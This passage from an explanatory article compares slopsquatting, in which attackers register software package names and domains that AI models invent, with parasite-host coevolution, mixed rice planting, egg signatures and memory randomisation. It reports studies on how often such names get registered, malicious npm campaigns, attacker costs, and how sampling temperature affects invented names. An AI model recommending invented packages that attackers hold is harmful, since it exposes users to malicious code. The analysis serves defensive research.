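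If attackers read such lists, they should have registered the published names more often than similar unpublished ones. Churilov wrote down the method before checking the registries. The 104 published names were those that all five AI models had invented, so the main comparison group was names that exactly four had invented. Matching the groups by name length and by how often the models gave each name left 87 published and 101 unpublished names.

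| | Published names registered | Unpublished names registered | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched names | 0 of 87 (0%) | 2 of 101 (2.0%) | −2.0 points (−6.9 to +2.5) |
| All names | 1 of 104 (1.0%) | 24 of 2,178 (1.1%) | −0.1 points (−1.1 to +4.2) |

Publication had no detectable effect, but the study could have detected only a very large one. It had an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the registration rate from 1 percent to about 10.5 percent, and would probably have missed a doubling or tripling. The upper limit of 2.5 points in the matched comparison looks more reassuring, but it depends on just two registrations. In the comparison with all unpublished names, the data are compatible with a rise from about 1 percent to about 5 percent.

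The accident also gave the names little publicity, because few people saw the archive. A list in a widely read news story might have had a different effect. Churilov had printed 13 of the names in earlier versions of the paper, where more people would see them, and somebody registered one of these as an empty package.

An attacker who questions several AI models would value the names that all of them give, because registering one such name could reach the users of every model. These names were also public, yet people registered them no more often than the others (second row of the table). Attackers may still have preferred the shared names, because registry rules had already made many of them unavailable.

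At least 23 of the names that the AI models suggested, 13 on npm and 10 on PyPI, already belonged to malicious packages before the test. The attackers may have been collecting the errors of earlier AI models, or they may have guessed the names, as the attacker who targeted the bank in the United Arab Emirates probably did. If a model instead learned such a name from the malicious package, the attacker's choice caused the AI error, rather than the error leading to the attack.

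### Who responds to whom?

There is even less evidence that AI developers have responded to these attacks. Churilov suggests that leading AI models now have such similar error rates because companies have selected their training text more carefully and their training methods have become more alike. Both changes would reduce many kinds of error, so they need not be responses to attackers.

Janzen's definition would require a developer to change a model or coding tool because attackers were registering invented names. None of the reports on PhantomRaven, the August campaign or the fake domains describes such a change. Developers may have made changes without announcing them.

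AI developers bear little of the loss from an attack, so they are under less pressure to respond, like a fox that loses only a meal when a rabbit escapes. They must also divide their attention between the names a model invents and all its other mistakes.

Registries have acted more visibly. In August 2025 npm removed the first 21 PhantomRaven packages. Loupia also reports that npm has changed how it treats install scripts, code in a package that used to run automatically during installation.

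Attackers seem to have adjusted to this. According to OpenSourceMalware, the August packages contain no install scripts, and their code runs when a program first loads the package. Loupia links this design to npm's change. The explanation is reasonable, but loading a malicious package was already dangerous before the change, and Sonatype writes that the code can also run at installation.

The publisher of PhantomRaven also reacted to exposure. Koi Security released its findings on October 29, 2025, and by November 4 the publisher had registered a new domain to deliver the code. Misal and Raj found that the later packages came from new accounts and favoured different groups of names, first those of add-ons for GraphQL, a data-query tool, then Babel add-ons, then tools for managing imports. Yet only two of the 259 lines of hidden code changed, and those held the address of the publisher's server.

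The publisher therefore changed only what defenders could put on a blocklist. Sonatype saw something similar in August, when the names changed during the campaign.

Some evidence suggests that attackers adapt to registries and security companies, which adapt to them in turn, but AI models have no clear part in this. Nothing suggests that PhantomRaven's publisher moved from GraphQL to Babel because AI models had stopped inventing the GraphQL names. For now, attackers look more like the mammal in Janzen's example, because they were registering plausible names before AI models started sending people to some of them.

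This could change if developers begin to train the errors away. Churilov cites a 2026 method by Spracklen and other colleagues that uses the registry to tell an AI model which of its names are real. They warn that an invented name will look real to the method if an attacker has already registered it. An attacker who registered a name for that purpose would be responding to a developer's defence. So far, the method would rarely have been misled, because only about 1 percent of invented names were registered for any purpose in six months.

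### Where evolution misleads

Even if attackers and AI developers were adapting to each other, they would not do it in the way that birds do.

Natural selection cannot plan, so a trait that harms a cuckoo today will not spread just because it might be useful in a hundred years. An attacker, however, can accept a disadvantage now for a later gain. 張 describes a campaign in which attackers first published clean versions of their packages to win trust and added the harmful code afterwards. In the postal marketplace case, Unit 42 found that the attacker had prepared the fake shop before registering its domain.

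Because attackers can plan ahead, harmless-looking registrations are hard to judge. A researcher may have registered an empty package under an invented name as a precaution, or an attacker may have registered it for later use. The registry's contents at a single point in time will not show which.

Defenders can plan too, whereas a reed warbler population cannot evolve a defence against a parasite it has never met. Lanyado and Eriksen both registered AI-invented names before any attacker did, and a developer can correct an error that nobody has exploited yet.

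Attackers also copy each other. Among cuckoos, a new egg pattern spreads only as fast as the birds that carry it leave offspring. An attacker can take up a stranger's method the day after reading about it. This makes the history of a campaign harder to reconstruct. OpenSourceMalware suspects that the August campaign grew out of one from April and May, because the two used similar server names and disguises and both took an interest in Russian banks. When two bird species share a long list of peculiar features, common descent is often the best explanation. Two campaigns that share such a list may have the same author, or one author may have copied the other. (Bacteria can also pass genes to unrelated neighbours, so copying of this kind is not entirely foreign to biology.)

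Failure also matters less to an attacker than to a brood parasite. If hosts reject every egg of a certain pattern, the pattern dies out. An attacker whose first 788 packages catch nobody can still profit from the 789th, and one who earns nothing can try something else. As long as attempts remain almost free, a defence that stops nearly all of them may still fail to drive attackers away.

Attackers can even change all their packages at once. The PhantomRaven packages fetched their real code from the publisher's servers each time somebody installed them. In March 2026 one server began to send a short, harmless message instead, and another stopped responding. Misal and Raj note that this effectively ended the data collection without any update on npm. The publisher could just as easily have made the packages more dangerous.

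AI models can change just as suddenly. A new inherited defence in a bird population starts in a few individuals and takes generations to spread, but when a company replaces the AI model behind its service, all its users switch together, often without noticing. Churilov requested a DeepSeek model by a general name that stood for version 3.2, but responses from the same period carried the label of a newer model. DeepSeek may have replaced the model during the test or shortly afterwards.

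Within a day, the old model's errors can therefore disappear and new ones can reach millions of people. But an update does not change downloaded copies of an older model, or files that already contain the old name. The recommendation to use react-codeshift would have stayed in the 237 repositories even if no AI model had ever written the name again.

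## How variety protects hosts, crops and computers

If an AI model spreads its errors over thousands of invented names, an attacker who holds one of them reaches fewer people. Many plants and animals are safer from parasites because they vary, and computer scientists have borrowed the idea. Variety helps in more than one way, and sometimes it helps only because the host knows which variant is its own.

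### Rare types and mixed fields

A parasite that is good at infecting one type of host is often bad at infecting others. Parasites therefore tend to adapt to the common types, and hosts of a rare type escape infection more often. Those hosts leave more young, so their type spreads until parasites adapt to it too. Biologists call this negative frequency-dependent selection. It can preserve many types in a population where one would otherwise take over.

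If parasites adapt to the common host types around them, they should infect local hosts more easily than hosts from elsewhere, and researchers can test whether they do. Sexual reproduction gives hosts varied offspring. The book chapter *Self- / Non-Self-Recognition and Local Adaptation* argues that, without this local advantage, parasites are unlikely to be the reason hosts reproduce sexually.

Being rare may protect a host only until a cuckoo evolves a matching egg. *How can distinct egg polymorphism be maintained in the rufescent prinia* models a songbird with several distinct egg types and the cuckoo that uses its nests. If a mutation produced a cuckoo egg that matched a previously unmatched type, that mutation would spread.

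The best-known experiment on variety took place in Yunnan, in south-western China. Farmers there grow a glutinous rice that sells well but easily catches blast, a fungal disease. For *Genetic diversity and disease control in rice*, Zhu and colleagues (2000) worked with farmers who planted mixtures of susceptible and resistant varieties in every rice field of five townships in 1998 and ten in 1999. Compared with plots of a single variety, blast in the mixtures was 94 percent less severe on the susceptible varieties, and their yield was 89 percent higher. According to Rice Today, the magazine of the International Rice Research Institute, farmers there later extended mixed planting to 100,000 hectares.

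Less disease may not explain all the extra yield. ECHOcommunity, a network for small-scale farming, points out that the glutinous plants were taller than their neighbours and may have caught more light. It adds that some of the combinations the researchers tried did not control blast, and that the farmers could easily separate the two kinds of grain because they harvested by hand.

Mixing can have such a large effect because blast spreads from plant to plant, so the reduction compounds with each round of infection. Suppose that each sick plant infects three others in a uniform field. In a mixed field where only a quarter of its neighbours are susceptible, it infects 0.75 on average. Starting from one sick plant, the fifth round brings 3^5 = 243 new cases in the uniform field but only 0.75^5 = 0.24 in the mixed one, about a thousandth as many.

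Slopsquatting mostly doesn't multiply this way. One developer installing a hostile package does not usually cause the next developer's AI model to recommend it, although people did copy react-codeshift into hundreds of repositories. If an AI model spreads the same errors evenly over four names instead of one, an attacker who has registered one of those names loses only three quarters of the victims.

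The Yunnan result is a poor guide to what variety usually achieves, even in biology. In 2019 Ekroth, Rafaluk-Mohr and King pooled 23 studies and found that genetic diversity also tends to protect hosts outside farming. Gibson and Nguyen (2020), in *Does genetic diversity protect host populations from parasites?*, combined 2,004 measurements from 102 studies of crops and other hosts. They too found that diversity protects hosts, but the strength of the effect varied widely with the setting.

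*Conventional Wisdom Revised in Terms of a Diversity‐Uncertainty Model* (2026) estimates that host diversity lowers parasite success by an average of 0.29 standard deviations (95 percent interval 0.02 to 0.57), based on 211 estimates from 48 studies, mainly of animals. If parasite success follows a bell curve, parasites do worse in an average diverse population than in about 61 percent of uniform ones, compared with 50 percent if diversity had no effect.

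### Eggs that work as signatures

Rice plants benefit from variety without recognising anything. Some birds gain more from it because each female knows her own eggs.

The tawny-flanked prinia, a small African warbler, lays eggs that look much alike within a clutch but differ greatly between females. Its parasite, the cuckoo finch, lays eggs in prinia nests that also vary, though less, and each female lays hers without regard to whether they match. Spottiswoode and Stevens (2011), in *How to evade a coevolving brood parasite*, compared the prinia with the red-faced cisticola, another host in the same part of Zambia. They swapped one egg in each nest for an egg from another female of the same species and waited to see whether the owner threw it out. They also measured how much any two eggs differed in colour, brightness and pattern, as a bird would see them.

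| | Tawny-flanked prinia | Red-faced cisticola |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference between eggs | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| Small difference that still led to rejection | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| Foreign eggs rejected in the experiment | 63 of 125 | 33 of 59 |
| Predicted rejection of real cuckoo finch eggs | 49% | 52% |

The differences have no unit. A quarter of the rejected eggs differed from the birds' own by less than the figure in the second row. Prinias therefore have more varied eggs than cisticolas but miss differences that a cisticola would notice. Both species should reject about half of the cuckoo finch's eggs, though the prediction for cisticolas is less certain because the researchers had only seven cuckoo finch eggs from cisticola nests.

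Fork-tailed drongos show how much the signatures themselves help protect hosts. These African birds are hosts of the African cuckoo, whose eggs look almost identical to the drongos' eggs. In *When perfection isn't enough*, Lund, Dixit and colleagues (2023) found that a statistical test using an egg's colour and pattern identified the species correctly only about two-thirds of the time, compared with half by guessing. But each drongo has to recognise only her own type of egg. From 114 egg-swapping experiments, the researchers predicted that drongos would reject 93.7 percent of cuckoo eggs laid in randomly chosen nests.

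They then calculated what would happen if every drongo laid the average drongo egg and every cuckoo the average cuckoo egg. The predicted rejection rate fell to 35.9 percent. Both figures come from a model and a sample of only 28 cuckoo eggs, but the gap between them is too large to be explained by the small remaining differences between the species.

Clear separation between the variants also matters. The eggs of a third Zambian host, the zitting cisticola, have a blue or white background, small speckles or large blotches, and pale or dark markings, in six combinations. Dixit, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Categorical identity signatures can reduce host error rates during brood parasitism*, found that these birds rejected 51 of 52 foreign eggs from a different category and kept 35 of 38 foreign eggs from the same category as their own. They threw out one of their own eggs in one of the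 90 experiments.

A host that sorts eggs in this way into n equally common categories will accept a randomly laid parasitic egg with probability 1/n, or about 17 percent of the time with six categories. The researchers estimated 15 percent from real cuckoo finch eggs, compared with 35 percent for prinias. The 2011 figures imply about 51 percent for prinias, so these estimates depend heavily on the experiments behind them. A stricter acceptance threshold normally makes a host reject more of its own eggs, but clear categories let the zitting cisticola accept fewer parasitic eggs while also rejecting fewer of its own.

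### Unpredictable combinations

An egg is easier to mimic if one of its features predicts the others. If blue eggs always had large blotches, a cuckoo finch that matched the colour would match the markings too. In *Hosts of avian brood parasites have evolved egg signatures*, Caves, Stevens and colleagues (2015) therefore asked whether the eggs of parasitised birds have less predictable combinations of features. They measured nine features of the eggs of 22 species of African warblers and weavers, 12 of which are hosts of a mimetic parasite in the study area.

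Their measure was entropy, which in information theory is the amount of uncertainty in a signal. If the features follow bell curves, it is

H = constant + log σ_1 + … + log σ_n + ½ log(det R)

where σ_i is the standard deviation of feature i among females and det R is a number that falls from 1 towards 0 as the features become more closely correlated. For two features with a correlation of 0.9, det R is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. Entropy then falls by as much as if the features were independent but one of them varied only 44 percent as much.

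The parasitised species had higher entropy, by 1.04 units on the researchers' scale. Caves and colleagues attribute this mainly to weaker correlations between features. The statistical evidence supports them, because weaker correlations were associated with parasitism however the researchers classified doubtful species, while greater variation in single features was not always. But in the main analysis, single features accounted for more of the difference, 0.63 units compared with 0.40 for weaker correlations.

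Varied eggs have drawbacks. A signature has to differ between females but stay the same within a clutch, and *Hosts elevate either within-clutch consistency or between-clutch distinctiveness of egg phenotypes* (Caves, Dixit and colleagues, 2021) found that hosts improve one or the other. *Repeatable randomness, invariant properties, and the design of biological signatures of identity* reports the same conflict among prinias, whose more distinctive patterns are also less consistent. A female with a very distinctive but inconsistent pattern is more likely to throw out one of her own eggs.

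Variety can also conflict with other things an egg needs, such as camouflage or protection from the sun. When people took village weavers to places without their usual cuckoo, their eggs became less varied in under 200 years, apparently because variety no longer helped enough to outweigh its drawbacks. Spottiswoode and Stevens cite evidence that the eggs changed in a direction that would protect them from sunlight.

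### Erratic escape

Some animals vary what they do from one moment to the next. A fleeing rabbit may turn sharply left or right without any pattern a fox could learn. In 1970 the biologists David Humphries and Peter Driver called this protean behaviour, after Proteus, a Greek sea god who changed shape to avoid capture. The behaviour has to be irregular enough that the predator cannot predict the prey's position or next move.

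Erratic escape had often been described, but no one had studied whether it lowers the risk of predation, according to *Prey jitters; protean behaviour in grouped prey*, which describes a test with people acting as predators.

The rabbit can benefit without recognising anything, as long as it can choose between directions that are about equally safe and the predator has to commit itself before the rabbit turns. A slopsquatting attacker also has to commit first, by registering a name before an AI model gives it to the victim. But unlike a fox, which can be in only one place, an attacker can hold hundreds of names at once and keep them for months.

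### Diverse programs and random addresses

Millions of computers run copies of the same software, so an attack that works on one usually works on the rest. *Building Diverse Computer Systems* (Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley, 1997) compared this uniformity with the diversity of living things and proposed varying programs at random without changing their intended behaviour.

Forrest and colleagues tried variety as a defence against a buffer overflow. In this attack, a program sets aside a fixed amount of memory for some input, such as a name, but fails to check the input's length. An attacker sends an input that is too long, and the excess overwrites neighbouring memory, including the address of the instruction the program will run next. To take control this way, the attacker has to know how the memory is arranged. Forrest and colleagues added a random amount of unused space to each block of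 memory, which disrupted a simple version of the attack.

Operating systems later adopted a broader version, address space layout randomisation, which places the main parts of a program at random positions in memory. The program still works because the system gives it the addresses of its parts. An outside attacker has to guess them, and a wrong guess usually crashes the program.

The protection depends on the number of possible positions. In 2004 Hovav Shacham and colleagues attacked a web server on a 32-bit computer, where there were only 2^16 = 65,536 possibilities. Their attack tried one position after another and succeeded after 216 seconds on average.

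Shuffling the memory again after every failed guess would not have helped much. An attacker who works through a fixed list of 65,536 positions needs about half that many tries on average. If the position changes after each guess, the average only doubles, to 65,536. Sixteen more random bits would multiply the work by 65,536, and the same attack would take about 164 days. Newer 64-bit computers have room for many more positions, although an attacker doesn't need to guess if a program leaks its own addresses.

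Software engineers have also tried to get diversity by having separate teams write the same program. If the teams make different mistakes, a majority vote among their programs should usually be right. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that such programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program for a missile-defence problem from the same specification, and the researchers ran each version on a million test inputs.

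Most versions were very reliable. But at least two versions failed on 1,255 of the inputs, about ten times as many as if they had failed independently. On a few inputs, as many as eight versions failed. Some inputs were harder to handle correctly, and programmers who had never met made similar mistakes on them. AI models from different companies likewise invent many of the same names.

Knight later worked with Cox, Evans and others on *N-Variant Systems*, which ran several variants of a program on the same input and compared their behaviour. The team built the variants so that an input that takes over one cannot take over the others in the same way, rather than relying on programs happening to fail differently. With address randomisation, for instance, two variants could use entirely separate ranges of addresses. An attack that supplies an address from one range would then fail in the other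 variant, and the difference would raise an alarm.

Nguyen-Tuong, Evans and colleagues stress in *Security through Redundant Data Diversity* that this defence needs no secrets, unlike other defences based on diversity. An attacker may know exactly how the variants differ and still have no single input that works on both. The drawback is that the computer has to run the program more than once.

### Knowing which variant is right

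A drongo remembers her own eggs, and a program has the correct addresses of its own parts. Variety makes foreign things stand out in both cases because the defender can compare them with private knowledge of what is its own. *Vive la difference* (Spottiswoode and Busch, 2019) includes this knowledge among four conditions that egg signatures share with the immune system, where cells learn to tolerate the body's own molecules. The others are a precise means of recognition, a host trait that can vary, and harm from both accepting what is foreign and rejecting what is one's own. The paper suggests that signatures are uncommon in nature because few hosts meet all four conditions.

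An AI model's invented names do not meet the condition of self-knowledge. If a model gives 1,000 developers 1,000 different wrong names for the same package, each developer sees one name with nothing to show that it is wrong, and the model has no private list to check it against. Similarly, differences between drongos' eggs would not help a drongo that had forgotten what her own looked like.

A feature can be "private" even if attackers can see it, as long as they cannot copy it. A cuckoo finch can look at the eggs in a prinia's nest, but it cannot change its own eggs to match. Package names lack this protection because an attacker who learns an invented name can register exactly that name. Adding a distinctive mark to the name would not make it harder to copy.

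The registry's list of packages can be used to distinguish real names from invented ones only until an attacker registers an invented name. A company's own list of approved packages would be closer to a drongo's memory, since outsiders cannot add to it. Parasites can make even a bird's reference less reliable by laying more eggs in its nest. The University of Exeter's *Cheats of the bird world* reports that prinias find it harder to tell their own eggs from the cuckoo finch's when the nest contains several foreign eggs.

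Comparing answers can reveal errors even when there is no reference to check them against, as in the systems that Cox and colleagues built. If an AI model answers the same question several times and names a different software package each time, the disagreement is a warning. This works only if right answers are more stable than wrong ones. Comparison would miss errors that recur every time, as some invented package names do, and it could raise a false alarm when two good packages suit the same task. A person or program must also compare the answers for the variety to protect anyone.

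Mixing varieties protects rice fields without any need for recognition. A rice plant can't tell which variety it is, but the fungus still reaches fewer plants that it can infect. In the same way, if an AI model's errors are spread across many names, each name an attacker registers catches fewer people, whether or not anybody can recognise an error. So the lack of a private reference rules out the comparison with egg signatures but not the one with mixed crops.

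That comparison is also imperfect. The Yunnan farmers mixed susceptible rice with resistant rice, but most invented names are susceptible because whoever registers one can exploit it. The closest equivalents of a resistant variety are the correct name and names that the registry reserves. Spreading errors over more unclaimed names is like planting many varieties that are each susceptible to a different strain of blast. The field is safer only while few of those strains are present, and an attacker can add a strain by registering another name.

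How much this weakens the protection depends on the price of a name. Suppose 400 people follow wrong addresses, and each is worth $1 to an attacker. If they all go to one domain that costs $10 to register, the attacker makes $390. If they are spread evenly across 200 such domains, each domain brings in only $2, so none is worth registering. But if names are free, as package names are, the attacker can register all 200 and still collect the full $400, though finding the names takes effort.

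Unpredictability, the rabbit's defence, could make it harder for attackers to find names worth registering. An attacker who questions the AI model often enough can collect 200 names that keep coming back, but names that the model gives only once are of no use, however cheap they are. The defence would need a very large number of possible names, just as memory randomisation needs many possible positions. If the model chose at random among ten familiar wrong names, the attacker could register all ten.

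Left and right may be equally good ways for the rabbit to escape, so it gives up little by choosing at random. But a question about a package may have only one correct answer, and an AI model that chooses its words more randomly may give that answer less often.

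## Randomising one model's answers

Extra randomness can spread an AI model's errors over more names, but it can also add errors. Whether this makes users safer depends on how many of those names an attacker holds.

### A million requests

An attacker's exposure is the number of requests times the error rate per answer times the share of the errors that fall on the attacker's names:

E = N × r × s

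Randomising should lower s, but it may raise r.

If an AI model answers a million requests with one package name each, and invents the name in 4 percent of them, it makes 40,000 errors. Suppose half of those errors are the same name and the rest are split evenly among 99 others, about 202 each. Randomising raises the error rate to 5 percent, but spreads the 50,000 errors evenly over the same 100 names, 500 each. The attacker registers the most common names first.

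| Names the attacker holds | Exposure before | Exposure after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 500 |
| 10 | 21,818 | 5,000 |
| 50 | 29,899 | 25,000 |
| 67 | 33,333 | 33,500 |
| 100 | 40,000 | 50,000 |

If the model's answers are randomised, an attacker with one name loses nearly all their victims, but an attacker with all 100 names gains another 10,000. An attacker with about 67 names gets the same number of victims either way.

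The number of names an attacker will hold depends mainly on the price of a name, which can be expressed as the number of victims needed to pay for it.

| Victims needed to pay for one name | Exposure before | Exposure after |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 202 | 40,000 (100 names) | 50,000 (100 names) |
| 202 to 500 | 20,000 (1 name) | 50,000 (100 names) |
| 500 to 20,000 | 20,000 (1 name) | 0 (no names) |

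Randomising stops the attack altogether if names are expensive to register. It does the most harm at moderate prices, because 99 names that were not worth registering before become profitable.

Packages belong in the first row, since uploading one is free. An attacker still has to find the names, but this is cheap too. Churilov's estimate of $1,160 for about 200,000 answers comes to 0.6 cents per answer. If the attacker asks the model in the example the same mix of questions as its users do, seeing all 100 names would take about 26,000 questions on average and cost about $150 before randomising. After randomising, it would take about 10,000 questions and cost about $60, because none of the names would be rare any more.

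Price matters more for domains. Registering all 250,000 of the unregistered domains that Unit 42 reports would cost $2.5 million at $10 each, so an attacker has to choose among them.

The example also assumes that the errors stay within 100 names, so a lot depends on how widely randomising really scatters them.

### What a higher temperature does

The obvious way to randomise an AI model's answers is to raise its temperature. Suppose a model is choosing between a correct and an invented package name, and at temperature 1 it gives the more likely name 95 percent of the time. The temperature formula reduces that to 88 percent at temperature 1.5 and 81 percent at temperature 2.

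When the model's most likely answer is the invented name, four users in five still receive it at temperature 2. Raising the temperature also increases the error rate from 5 percent to 12 and then 19 percent when the most likely answer is correct. A higher temperature therefore does little to scatter a strong error and creates new errors where the model used to be right. Scattering only the errors would require knowing which answers were wrong, and a system that could identify them could withhold them instead.

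Spracklen and colleagues ran the best-known test of how temperature affects invented package names, but it used four models from 2023 and 2024 and is now mostly of historical interest. The models wrote Python at a range of temperatures. For the OpenAI models, the share of package mentions that were invented rose slightly between temperatures 0 and 1 and sharply between 1 and 2, reaching 8.9 percent for GPT-4 and 31.8 percent for GPT-3.5. The open models allowed temperatures up to 5, and at the highest settings they named more invented packages than real ones.

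The researchers also tried discarding unlikely tokens before the draw. The error rate rose slightly, by 1.16 percent on average, though it should have fallen if the errors came from unlucky draws. They took this as a sign that a model would still invent packages if it always chose the most likely token.

Zheng and colleagues tested four models in Rust at five temperatures from 0 to 2 and found that temperature had no significant effect (p = 0.49). The choice of model mattered more. One model's rate stayed between 20.65 and 21.10 percent even when they raised the temperature to 5.

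That is weak evidence that a high temperature is harmless. The count probably includes many correct references to Rust's standard library, which could hide a change in the real errors. A temperature of 5 normally produces a lot of nonsense, so it is also odd that it made no difference. Perhaps a fixed cut-off on unlikely tokens limited its effect.

Unit 42 ran its prompts about web addresses at three temperatures and counted the addresses that did not lead to a working site.

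| Temperature | Share of unique addresses that did not resolve |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 34.64% |
| 0.7 | 32.52% |
| 1.5 | 43.10% |

Unit 42 concludes that a high temperature considerably increases the danger. But the figures are shares of unique addresses. Each address counts once, however often the models gave it, so the figures do not measure the risk per answer.

Suppose 1,000 people ask for the same login page and 100 of them get a wrong address. If all 100 get the same wrong address, the answers contain two unique addresses, and 50 percent of those are wrong. If they get 100 different wrong addresses, 99 percent of the 101 unique addresses are wrong. In both cases, 10 percent of the answers are wrong. An attacker who controls one wrong address reaches 100 people in the first case and only one in the second, so the share of wrong unique addresses can go up while exposure goes down. The rise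 to 43.10 percent could mean that the models made more errors, or only that their errors varied more.

Most of these addresses are also useless to an attacker. In 49.7 percent of them the invented part was a page on a real domain, and in 39.5 percent it was a subdomain, a prefix that only the domain's owner can create. Only 10.8 percent, or about 87,630 addresses, had a domain that nobody had registered. That count is hard to reconcile with Unit 42's total of 250,000 unregistered domains, because 87,630 addresses cannot contain more than 87,630 domains. Unit 42 does not break down the registrable addresses by temperature.

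Its cases do show that some errors persist at a high temperature. Both models produced the domain that an attacker later used for the fake postal marketplace at all three temperature settings. In response to one question about the marketplace's administrative dashboard, a model gave the same invented address at 0.1, 0.7 and 1.5.

### Drawing at random or taking the likeliest word

*Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, by Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026), is the most direct recent comparison for packages. They tested eight open models small enough to run on a single graphics card. They had another AI model write coding tasks from the descriptions of 1,000 popular packages in each of four languages (Python, JavaScript, Ruby and Rust), then asked the eight models to list useful packages for each task.

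The researchers checked the names against registry lists from March 2026. They added each language's built-in modules to the lists, because leaving them out makes correct answers look like errors. In one set-up, the decoder drew at random from the 50 most likely tokens at temperature 1, and in another it always took the most likely token. They ran everything three times.

On average, 29.7 percent of package mentions were invented when the models drew tokens at random, and 25.6 percent when they used the most likely token. Individual models' average results across the four languages differ widely.

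| AI model | Random drawing | Likeliest token |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 38.9% | 51.7% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 23.0% | 23.0% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 37.9% | 23.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.4% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.6% | 30.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 15.9% | 17.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 46.9% | 23.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 26.3% | 18.8% |

The smallest DeepSeek model did worse in all four languages when it chose the most likely token, and Mistral did slightly worse on average. The overall gain comes from two very small models, Gemma 1B and Qwen 1.5B. Without them, the average is 25.5 percent with random sampling and 26.4 percent with the most likely token.

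Two models each have the same figures under both set-ups in every language. This would be very unlikely if one set-up really drew at random, so the data may contain a mistake. Leaving those two models out changes the averages only slightly, to 30.7 and 25.3 percent.

The models also named fewer packages when they always took the most likely token, which the rates per mention don't show. In Python, the total fell from about 80,000 with random drawing to 48,000. The number of invented mentions therefore fell by more than half, from about 19,800 to 9,200, although the rate fell only from 24.7 to 19.3 percent. Djire and colleagues also scored how well the recommendations matched a set of real packages relevant to the task, and the shorter lists scored best of the methods they compared in this way.

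When the researchers put a fabricated package name into the prompt, choosing the most likely token gave little protection. A name the user has just supplied is often the most likely one to come next.

How often the same invented name comes back also matters to an attacker, but Djire and colleagues did not measure this. When the model always picks the likeliest token, everyone who asks it the same question gets practically the same answer. The error rate can therefore fall while exposure rises. Suppose random sampling produces an invented name in 20 percent of answers to a question, with a different name each time. Always picking the likeliest token would instead give every user who asks that question the same invented name if the likeliest answer is wrong, and no invented name if it is right.

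### Asking more than once

Randomness might also help detect errors. A coding tool could ask the AI model the same question five times and keep a package name only if it appears every time. An invented name with a 10 percent chance of appearing in each answer would pass this test once in 100,000 tries.

In the example of a million requests, suppose the most common invented name comes back every time and the other 99 come back rarely. The test then removes nearly all of the 20,000 scattered errors, and the error rate falls from 4 to about 2 percent. But the most common name always passes the test, so the attacker who holds it, who is also the most likely to succeed, still reaches 20,000 people.

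The repeat test by Spracklen and colleagues, in which many invented names came back in all ten runs, suggests that the problem is real.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors that models repeat when answering general-knowledge and science questions. For each question, they took the model's most likely answer and sampled 15 more at temperature 0.5. They called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers were wrong and meant the same thing. Across nine models of different sizes, the larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than the smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more.

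They also tested a detector that treats disagreement between answers as a warning. Its score is the chance that it ranks a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, so guessing would score 50 percent. The detector scored between 82 and 92 percent on scattered errors, but only between 36 and 54 percent on self-consistent errors, which is about the same as guessing or worse.

The low scores follow partly from the definition, since a detector that relies on disagreement can't find any when all the answers agree. But other detectors, including one that used the model's internal activity, also did worse on these errors.

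*From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) tested whether raising the temperature further would bring out disagreement that a low setting hides, using five temperatures from 0.3 to 1.2. The answers varied more at higher temperatures, but detection did not consistently improve, because some of the new variation was unrelated to errors. The best temperature depended on the set of questions.

In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) built a coding agent that looks up each Python package and judges whether its registry entry looks suspicious. The agent asks the AI model again, at a higher temperature, only if it flags the package's name.

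Raj and Sahu tried it with a small Llama model on 300 prompts, 105 of which they had written to provoke errors. The first answer failed the checks on 114 prompts. Asking again at a higher temperature fixed 28 of them, about a quarter, and the other 86 failed again. Raj and Sahu did not test a second attempt at the original temperature, so some or all of those 28 might have passed without the increase.

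### Varying the correct answers

Several genuine packages can often do the same job, so an AI model could vary which one it recommends. This could limit the damage when an attacker takes over one of those packages. It would not reduce slopsquatting, because the model would still invent the same package names just as often.

Models' answers currently show little variety. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) gave eight models 525 Python tasks without saying which code library to use. Each model used only 32 to 39 different libraries, and all of them favoured NumPy, a very popular library for numerical work. Twist and colleagues found NumPy in answers to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solutions did not use it.

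The 2025 paper *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* proposes that AI models learn from public code in which popular tools already dominate, then make those tools even more popular by recommending them.

Twist and colleagues also asked each model 100 times to start each of five kinds of project. The commercial models, whose default temperature was 1, used a wider range of libraries than the open ones, whose defaults were 0.6 to 0.7. The two groups differ in many other ways, so temperature may not be the reason. For a database project, all eight models used the same library in at least 99 of 100 answers, so a temperature of 1 was not enough to produce variety for that project.

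Spreading users over more packages has mixed effects on security. Suppose 1,000 developers all use one package, which has a 1 percent chance of being taken over each year. The expected number of victims is 10 a year. If the developers divide evenly among ten packages with the same risk, the expected number is still 10, because there are ten packages to attack, each with 100 users. But taking over one package now affects only 100 developers, and each package is a less attractive target.

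Randomising works less well if the less popular packages are easier to take over. According to *Empirical Evaluation of AI-Assisted Software Package Selection* (2025), packages differ substantially in quality, security and maintenance, so recommending them at random would give some users a worse one. Choosing at random from a short list of vetted packages would avoid most of these problems.

Raising the temperature to get more variety could also produce more invented package names. Spracklen and colleagues found that models that named a wider range of packages had higher error rates. This may be partly because each new invented name widens the range, but the finding gives no reason to expect more variety without more errors.

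### Less accurate, less repeatable, harder to watch

The temperature setting normally applies to the whole answer, so raising it to vary the package names can also damage the code around them. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, measured this for four open models on programming, mathematics and reasoning questions. They typically sampled 1,500 answers per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures.

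Nearly all the questions followed one of two patterns. In the first, the model was right at temperature 0 and became less reliable as the temperature rose. In the second, it was wrong at temperature 0, improved as the temperature rose to some point, and then got worse. On many of the easier questions in the second group, a little randomness was enough to move the model off its wrong first choice. At very high temperatures, the models got almost everything wrong.

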